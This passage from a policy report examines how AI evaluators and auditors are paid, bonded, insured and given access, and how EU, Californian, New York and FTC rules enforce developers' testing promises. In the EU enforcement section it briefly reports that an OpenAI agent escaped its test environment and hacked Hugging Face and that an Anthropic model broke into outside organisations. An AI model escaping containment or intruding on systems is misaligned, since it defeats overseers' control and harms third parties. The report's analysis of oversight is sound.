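AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, from which a neutral body would hire auditors and assign them by lot. Back-checks might even be easier than in Gujarat, since a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But two competent teams can get different results if one tries harder to bring out a dangerous ability, so a bonus for matching the second team might discourage auditors from trying new methods. There may also be too few auditors to choose from. Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring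 audits of AI developers, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the profession the law describes does not exist yet.

### Paying auditors of AI companies to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how a government might pay private auditors of AI companies when it can't tell the good auditors from the bad ones. In the model, companies race to bring a new AI system to market, and a company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. A high-quality auditor catches unsafe companies 60% of the time in the main version, and a low-quality one never does. High-quality auditing costs the auditor 1 unit more than low-quality auditing. Auditors and companies gradually copy their more successful peers.

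A bounty for each unsafe company costs the government nothing unless an auditor finds one, but in the model it discourages good auditing. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safe to be. They behave safely under a good auditor, who then finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses 1, while a bad auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in good work, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still find no unsafe companies.

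A large reward did reduce defection in the running example, because Bobble had to build the assistant without knowing whether the inspector would test it. If Bobble could see that the inspector had already bought the testing equipment, it would have the same options as the companies in the model.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. They call these payments "Vigilant Incentives". With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose client behaves safely comes out ahead by 0.2. A bad auditor's client behaves unsafely, so the auditor loses the payment and breaks even. The payment needs to be only slightly larger than the extra cost of good work.

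Even then, some auditors become complacent after companies have been safe for a while. Payments can also do harm when the risk from AI is low, because auditors then slow down companies that society would prefer to move quickly. Bova and colleagues find that this matters less if a disaster would also hurt people outside the industry, which seems likely for the most capable systems.

The scheme's weak point is that the government has to learn about the failures that auditors miss. It might do so by tracking accidents involving AI, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until someone used it, and taking back an auditor's fee would do little to make up for a catastrophe. Auditors might also be reluctant to join a scheme in which one mistake could ruin them. The benefits are also weaker when the model has 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than when it has 50.

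Bova and colleagues also warn that bounties would tempt auditors to fake or exaggerate problems. Reputation can create the same temptation if customers admire the auditors who expose the most companies. Bova and colleagues suggest that rating systems should reward auditors for truthfulness instead.

### Rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for auditing frontier developers that would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait for a cooling-off period. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

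Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat fund is one model, and public money is another. Just changing when auditors are paid might also help. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront, so that an agency would get its fee whatever rating it gave.

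The four assurance levels address a different weakness, that an independent auditor can still be wrong if it relies on what the company says. To move from the first level to the second, an auditor would need more confidential information and have to examine the whole company, including AI systems the company uses only internally. Auditors would state the level in each report, so that a customer could tell a brief check of one product from a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to pilot the two highest levels, which would depend partly on new technology for giving auditors secure access.

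They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of company accounts. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules, standards and budget, as NTIA explains. Such a body could organise back-checks of AI audits, although developers would have to give a second team access.

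The White House accord of September 2026, under which six companies promised to hire auditors, has few rules of this kind. It names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Audits that keep the promise could therefore vary widely in quality. A developer might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

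Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a related complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics have a commercial interest in stricter rules, because entry requirements would keep out some of their cheaper rivals. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and Sullivan leads a group that wrote a body of knowledge for AI auditors, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). Still, undercutting seems to have happened in Gujarat, where the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one properly.

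Desai asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of quality. These requirements are sensible, but they would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's rules already included qualifications and penalties, but its audits became much more accurate only after the plants lost control over who audited them and how much they paid.

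### When a public body should inspect

A government could also carry out the inspections itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, eight from the United States and one from the European Union. These include the certification of aircraft, radio equipment and medical software, and audits of company accounts and of cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

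Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, for example, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, which is less dangerous and comes in a huge variety, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government oversees the auditors.

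Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for choosing AI auditors. They first ask how critical an audit is, then who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it. They conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the most sensitive tests, such as those that examine a model's inner workings for abilities useful in making weapons. Private auditors, supervised by a public body, could check a company's management and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

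This would take far more people than a small institute has. Stein and colleagues estimate that gathering evidence about a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. They also scaled the staffing of other regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. AI would need 600 to 900 public auditors if it were regulated like aviation, but fewer than 30 if it were regulated like company accounts, where private firms do most of the work. These figures are rough, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2024.

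Stein and colleagues compared who inspects in each industry but did not measure whether the inspections work. Aviation is among the industries where public bodies are most involved, yet by the time of the 737 MAX crashes its American regulator had let Boeing certify nearly all of its own work. A public inspector does not need a developer's fees, but it may still have too few staff or find it convenient to rely on the developer's own tests.

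Bova and colleagues compare their private auditors with a government regulator that is just as good at catching unsafe companies. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour because it never lowers its standards. But it also keeps slowing companies down when the risks are too low to justify it, whereas private auditors in the model lose interest. Bova and colleagues therefore favour private auditors when nobody knows how large the risks are. A government more worried about a catastrophe than about a delay could still reasonably choose to inspect the most dangerous systems itself.

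## Contracts, deposits and insurance

Changing who inspects does not guarantee an inspection, because a private auditor or a government institute may still be tempted to skip a test. Either can make its promise more believable by posting a bond, which is money it loses if someone shows that it broke the promise.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a party would gain *g* by breaking its promise, and others could prove the breach with probability *p*. With a bond of *B*, breaking the promise costs *pB* on average, so the party keeps its word if *B* is at least

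*g* / *p*.

Alice gains 7 by skipping a test. A bond of 7 would be enough to offset that gain if Bobble could prove every skipped test, but she would need to post a bond of 70 if it could prove only one in ten.

Instead of a test, Bobble could post a bond to guarantee that the assistant won't steal. Bobble would gain 125 by betraying Alice, so if she could always prove a theft, a bond of 125 would keep it honest. But Bobble plans to disguise the theft as a malfunction. If Alice could prove only one theft in ten, the bond would have to be 1,250, which is 25 times the profit from the whole deal.

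A deposit also ties up money. At an interest rate of 10%, a deposit of 70 that earns nothing costs Alice 7 a year, as much as the test. An interest-bearing account avoids this cost, but a small evaluator may not have 70 to deposit.

Mistaken forfeitures make bonds even more expensive. If an evaluator that runs the test still loses its bond with probability *f*, the bond has to be *g*/(*p* − *f*). With *p* at 10% and *f* at 2%, Alice needs a bond of 87.5 and loses 1.75 on average even though she always tests. Her earnings fall from 18 to 16.25, which is what she earned without a binding promise.

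### Who holds the money and who decides

If Alice's bond went to Bobble when she skipped the test, it might not hold her to her promise. Once Bobble had delivered the assistant, she could offer Bobble 3 to release her. An honest Bobble would accept because it gets nothing if she tests, and a dishonest Bobble would accept gladly.

A larger bond could even give Bobble a reason to sabotage the test. If Alice owed Bobble 70 for missing a deadline, Bobble could send the login details too late and collect the 70 instead of the 25 it would earn from an honest deal.

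The arrangement is safer if a bank holds the bond for a fixed fee and forfeited money goes to someone who can neither cause nor excuse a breach, such as an unconnected charity. An arbitrator with no stake in the outcome should decide whether to return the bond. A government agency that both ruled on breaches and kept the money would have a reason to find breaches.

It is often hard to prove that somebody did not do something, so the rules can put the burden of proof on Alice. She might get her deposit back only if she gives the arbitrator the programmer's signed report and the test records by a fixed date. She would then lose the deposit almost every time she skipped a test, and a deposit of 7 would be enough. Bobble should post its own deposit for delivering the assistant on time, so that Alice doesn't lose hers because of its delays.

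These rules suit a promise to run 200 listed tasks on a named version of a model by March 1, but not a promise to test "thoroughly". If arbitrators disagree so much about what counts as thorough that a careful evaluator is as likely to lose its bond as a careless one, *p* equals *f* and no bond is large enough to give the evaluator a reason to be careful.

### Bonds on coal mines

American coal mining uses bonds on a large scale. Under a 1977 federal law, a company must post a bond before it can open a surface mine. The bond must be large enough to pay for the regulator to restore the land if the company abandons it. The regulator returns the money in stages, as the company refills the pit, replants the land and shows over several years that the plants have survived.

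Mine restoration bonds fit the formula well. A company that abandons a mine saves roughly the cost of restoring it, and anyone can see an unfilled pit, so *p* is close to 1. The bond can therefore be about equal to that cost.

The scheme's best-known weakness is that some states let financially strong companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay without setting any money aside. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy. Peabody alone had more than $1 billion in self-bonds, which it replaced with bonds from outside companies when it left bankruptcy in 2017. A self-bond is worth least when the company is in financial trouble, which is also when the company is most likely to abandon a mine. An AI developer that offered its own guarantee in place of a deposit would create the same risk.

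### What access agreements contain

An access agreement is the contract that sets what an evaluator may see, test and publish. Most of these contracts are private, but OpenAI published excerpts from some of its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and several evaluators described their terms in late 2026.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with a fuller assessment planned for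 2027. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

The versions of a model that evaluators receive also vary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

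Access to employees is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

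Confidentiality clauses can be broad. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the evaluator's own findings from unreleased models and the terms of the contract. A model counts as unreleased if that version isn't public when the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator that tested an early version might therefore still need permission to publish after the launch, because the released version is different.

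Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when. This secrecy should reassure developers, but it also makes a cancelled test harder for outsiders to notice.

In 2025, OpenAI offered all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money. METR accepts access and computing credits but no fees for its risk assessments, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

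Evaluators' right to publish has changed quickly. The 2025 excerpts required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. METR's report on GPT-5 that year left out some long extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist and background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

Anthropic could have blocked a later METR review of an Anthropic risk report or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had taken on that review before October 15, 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results.

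METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

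Anthropic cut nothing from the earlier review, when it had a veto, but cut a great deal from the later one, when its right to make cuts was narrower. This may be because the earlier review was fairly light and based on a single internal report, while the later team had seen many more trade secrets. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for the public to check.

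The OpenAI pilots have similar terms. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

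A developer may also want to delay publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a fault that criminals could exploit, but without a firm deadline it could hold back a report until it no longer matters.

If OpenAI withdraws or refuses access, Transluce can complain to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The published terms include no compensation for lost access and no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

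### Which clauses an evaluator could enforce

A signed contract does not always give the evaluator a useful remedy. Courts usually award damages for the loss a breach caused, and if a developer cuts off an unpaid evaluator's access after two weeks, the evaluator has lost little except some staff wages. The public may have lost much more, but it is not a party to the contract. Courts also seldom order one organisation to keep cooperating with another.

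| If the developer breaks a promise to | The evaluator could |
|---|---|
| pay a fee or cover computing costs | sue for the amount |
| give access to a named model for a fixed time | sue, but probably recover little |
| consider requests for more access | do little, because the developer decides |
| remove only confidential information | object, but struggle to prove the real motive |
| let it disclose refusals and cuts | publish them, and rely on the contract if the developer sues |

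The right to disclose refusals and cuts is probably the most valuable of these. The evaluator can use it without going to court first, while a developer that wanted to stop the disclosure would have to sue. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Without this right, a contract with secret terms might prevent an evaluator from saying which promise the developer had broken.

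The effect of disclosure depends on how the public reacts, but a bond would add a direct financial cost. For example, a developer could deposit $20 million and lose it if the evaluator did not have working access to a named model for 30 days before its release. Login records would make a breach easy to prove, so the deposit would need to be only slightly larger than the developer's gain from keeping the evaluator out. That gain could still be large if the test might delay an important launch.

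The parties would have to draft such a clause carefully, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment far larger than the likely loss from a breach, which they regard as a penalty. The bond formula is based instead on what a party gains by breaking its promise and how often others can prove the breach. Courts are less likely to object on these grounds to a bond required by law, like those for coal mines.

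The published terms of these agreements include no deposit that the developer would lose by withholding access. As far as the public record of the agreements shows, no developer has yet posted a bond for an evaluation.

### Insurance as a reason to inspect

Another way to put money at stake is to require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people harmed by their products. In several American proposals, the state would license private organisations to certify AI developers. The developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which would create a conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a lenient auditor keeps its fee when something goes wrong.

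However, an insurer is no better able than Alice to commit to testing. Suppose the insurer covers her against the loss of 100 and can pay 7 to test the assistant before the policy starts. Catching a theft would save the insurer 100, as it would have saved Alice without insurance, so the insurer has no reason to test unless Bobble defects at least 7% of the time.

The insurer has an advantage because it covers many people at once. If 1,000 customers use the same assistant, one test protects a total value of 100,000, and testing is worthwhile even if Bobble defects only 0.007% of the time. A liability insurer would also count harm to outsiders, which Alice might ignore.

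A liability policy would not normally cover a theft that Bobble had planned, so this kind of insurance is better suited to harm caused by carelessness. But it can also encourage carelessness. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $5 million a year and lower the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. An uninsured developer that could pay for the accident would buy the safeguard, because it reduces expected losses by $10 million a year. A developer with full insurance at a fixed premium would save $5 million a year by leaving the safeguard out.

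An insurer that inspects can charge a developer $10 million more when a safeguard is missing, which gives the developer a reason to install it. But if each inspection costs $1 million, the insurer gains from inspecting only when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the safeguard is missing. Refusing cover until an inspector has signed a report would make the inspection harder to skip.

Catastrophes are a more serious problem, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $100 billion. If an inspection reduced the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $2 million to the insurer. Governments could require higher limits, but few insurers could pay claims that large, especially if a fault in one widely used model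 harmed many of their customers at once.

Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and the most dangerous AI systems have almost none. Inspection is more valuable when insurers have little other evidence, but they don't know which findings predict losses. Competing insurers might then win customers by asking fewer questions, and discover only years later that they charged too little.

A very large developer might prefer to insure itself through a company it owns. That would satisfy a badly written rule without putting any outsider's money at risk, much like coal companies' self-bonds.

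### AI insurance in 2026

Some insurance for AI was on sale by 2026, mainly for businesses that sell or use ordinary AI products. The German insurer and reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies that pay for losses from faulty AI tools, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Both companies assess a system before they cover it, so these policies create a financial reason to test. But they cover errors such as a chatbot's wrong answers, which happen more often and cost much less than the disasters that worry evaluators of frontier models.

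Other insurers wanted to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' outstanding requests for exclusions, "one way or the other". Either decision would be clearer than a policy that doesn't mention AI. Under such a policy, the insurer may never examine the risk and then dispute the claim. But an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect it.

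Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. This would create demand for cover without a new law for the whole industry. Two coauthors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that would benefit from this demand. The requirement would support inspection only if the policy had a high enough limit and the insurer could get the access that evaluators are still negotiating.

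## Legal duties and liability for broken promises

An evaluator that a developer shuts out can usually do little more than sue for its own small losses. Governments have two stronger tools. They can require the evaluation by statute, so that it no longer depends on a promise, or they can leave promises voluntary and punish companies that mislead the public.

Legal duties and liability both raise a developer's commitment power. If breaking a promise leads to a fine of *F* with probability *p*, the developer will give up to *pF* more to keep it. The size of the effect therefore depends on how large the fines are and how likely a regulator is to impose them.

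### The EU's right to test a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society, but the Act lets them run those tests themselves.

The Act also allows the European Commission to test the models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered doesn't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. When requesting access, the Commission must give its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

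A further regulation sets out how much access the Commission can get. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the Commission to ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. If necessary, the Commission can also make the company switch off logs of the testers' activity, which might otherwise help the company learn how to pass later tests.

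The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the Act, the same limit applies to refusing access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a limit of 1%. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Before it takes such a step, the AI Office may negotiate with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer under investigation could therefore turn a promise of outside testing into a duty, which would make the promise easier for customers to believe.

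The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed it. Under its safety chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could be easy to meet while evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offered too little time or money might get no suitable applicants.

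The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and question other companies more closely. In May 2026, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, the Commission asked, among other things, what access the companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

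The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two incidents from that summer, described in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the answers were also inadequate, the office could move on to an evaluation.

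The investigation may show what the Act covers. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no power over either incident. If they are right, the Commission could test models already on the market but might have no say over how developers test unreleased ones, even though testing is most useful before release.

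### Published safety plans in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a "framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. The report must describe the involvement of any outside evaluators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, but a company that used none can say so.

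SB 53 makes a developer's published policy, or framework, enforceable. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test every new model, skipping a test is a violation.

However, the company writes the framework and can change it. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, it has to publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. A developer could therefore legally drop a promise of outside testing just before a launch and explain why a few weeks later, though the explanation might embarrass it.

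Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, but the law makes violations easier to discover because developers can't use contracts or company rules to stop certain employees from reporting them. One of these employees could tell the attorney general that the company had skipped a promised test. The state's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so outsiders will have to wait to see how the law is working.

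New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendments brought the act close to California's law. They adopted the same $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

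Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report as required. Members of the public can't sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules as broad. The department might use that power to decide how precise a company's published plan has to be.

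Neither state requires an outside evaluation, but Illinois does. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

### Safety promises as advertising

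The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act on a broken promise without an AI law because it has had the power to pursue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices since 1938. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

Suppose Bobble's website says that an independent programmer tests every assistant before delivery. If Bobble cancelled the tests but left that sentence on its website, the FTC could call it deception, even if no assistant stole anything. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the website said only that Bobble "takes testing seriously". It might also have a weak case over a promise that Bobble made to a government but never advertised, because customers would not have relied on it.

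The FTC brought a similar case against Facebook in 2011. The agency alleged, among other things, that Facebook had given some apps a "verified" badge and claimed to have checked their security when it had not. Facebook settled without paying a fine. It agreed to an order that banned further deception about privacy and required an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

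The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order, and violations can add up when a company has millions of customers. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an FTC order. Outside assessments of the company had been less effective. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls adequate for 2015 to 2017, a period that included much of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of users.

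The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An agency looking for deception would normally compare a company's marketing with records of its actual safeguards. The FTC has made no finding of wrongdoing and has not said which statements it is examining. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

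The FTC also planned to request information from METR. An evaluator's records could show whether a developer gave the access it advertised, which would make a broken promise easier to prove. But developers may become more guarded if they expect a regulator to read whatever they show an evaluator. Developers give METR access voluntarily, so METR has little protection against them sharing less.

### A fine compared with an early release

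| Law | Does it require an outside test? | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the AI Office decides to run one | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
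| FTC Act | No | FTC | Usually none at first, then more than $50,000 per violation of an order |

The smallest developer that counts as large in California takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than its revenue for a day. Christoph calculates that 3% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion, so Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than two minutes.

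Consider a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. Its new model will raise revenue by 12%, and a promised outside test would delay the release by a month. Skipping the test brings in an extra

$10 billion × 12% ÷ 12 = $100 million.

California's fine would cancel 1% of this gain, even if the attorney general were sure to impose it, so the state would have to prove 100 separate violations to cancel all of it. In the EU, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is enough to outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it is more than one in three. With a ceiling of 1%, as in Christoph's account, the maximum fine would only equal the gain, even if the company were certain to pay it.

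The gain could be much smaller than $100 million, because that figure is revenue rather than profit and some customers would have bought the model a month later anyway. It could also be larger if a month's delay let a competitor release first and win customers permanently. Under any of these assumptions, California's fine is too small to deter a large developer by itself. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also attract a lot of bad publicity, which might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

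Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and a heavier one might tempt them to check less often, as in the paradox of penalties. The Commission's threat to withdraw a model from the EU market is stronger. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU and all of that fifth depended on the model, a year's exclusion would cost it $2 billion. But European companies and governments that relied on the model would lose too, so the Commission would be in the same position as the ministry that threatened to drop its payroll software.

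### Why companies may promise less

If the law punishes broken promises, companies can avoid liability by promising little or nothing. A careful lawyer will advise a company to replace "an outside team will test every model for six weeks before release" with "we will consider outside testing where appropriate". The second statement is almost impossible to violate, and it gives customers very little to rely on.

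A company that fully intends to keep its word still has a reason to be vague, because it may fail by accident, such as when an evaluator pulls out at the last minute. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 5% and a precise promise brings in extra business worth $2 million. If every broken promise led to a $1 million fine, an honest company would lose $50,000 on average, so it would still make the promise. But that fine is too small to stop the developer in the last example from skipping the test. A $100 million fine would be just large enough to cancel the developer's gain, but it would cost an honest company $5 million on average, which is more than the promise brings in, so the company would be better off with the vague sentence.

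A good-faith defence reduces this problem. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, legislators exempted false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This lets honest companies speak more freely, but a dishonest company could also claim the defence in court.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. A company that discloses more than its rivals also takes on more legal risk, and a shared duty to disclose reduces this disadvantage.

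Mandatory disclosure works well for facts, such as whether an outside evaluator tested a model. When developers must report this, customers can compare them without guessing what silence means. But a duty to publish a plan doesn't guarantee that the plan is precise. A developer could describe its approach to outside testing over several pages without committing to do any.

A law can deal with vague promises by setting a minimum requirement. Illinois requires an audit every year, so a company there gains nothing by being vague about whether one will take place. It may still try to be vague about what the auditors will examine. The most useful disclosures for a buyer are probably the date of each test, the version of the model and any access the developer refused, since these leave less room for careful wording than a statement of principles.

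### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier developers and their models. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). No US federal law requires these evaluations, so the draft would make a voluntary practice mandatory.

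One of safety advocates' two main objections to the draft was that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. That bill includes standards and licences for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

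Gujarat's experience suggests that Bullock is right to worry. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But a flat fee doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier public statements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and included a section on regulatory authority "with teeth".

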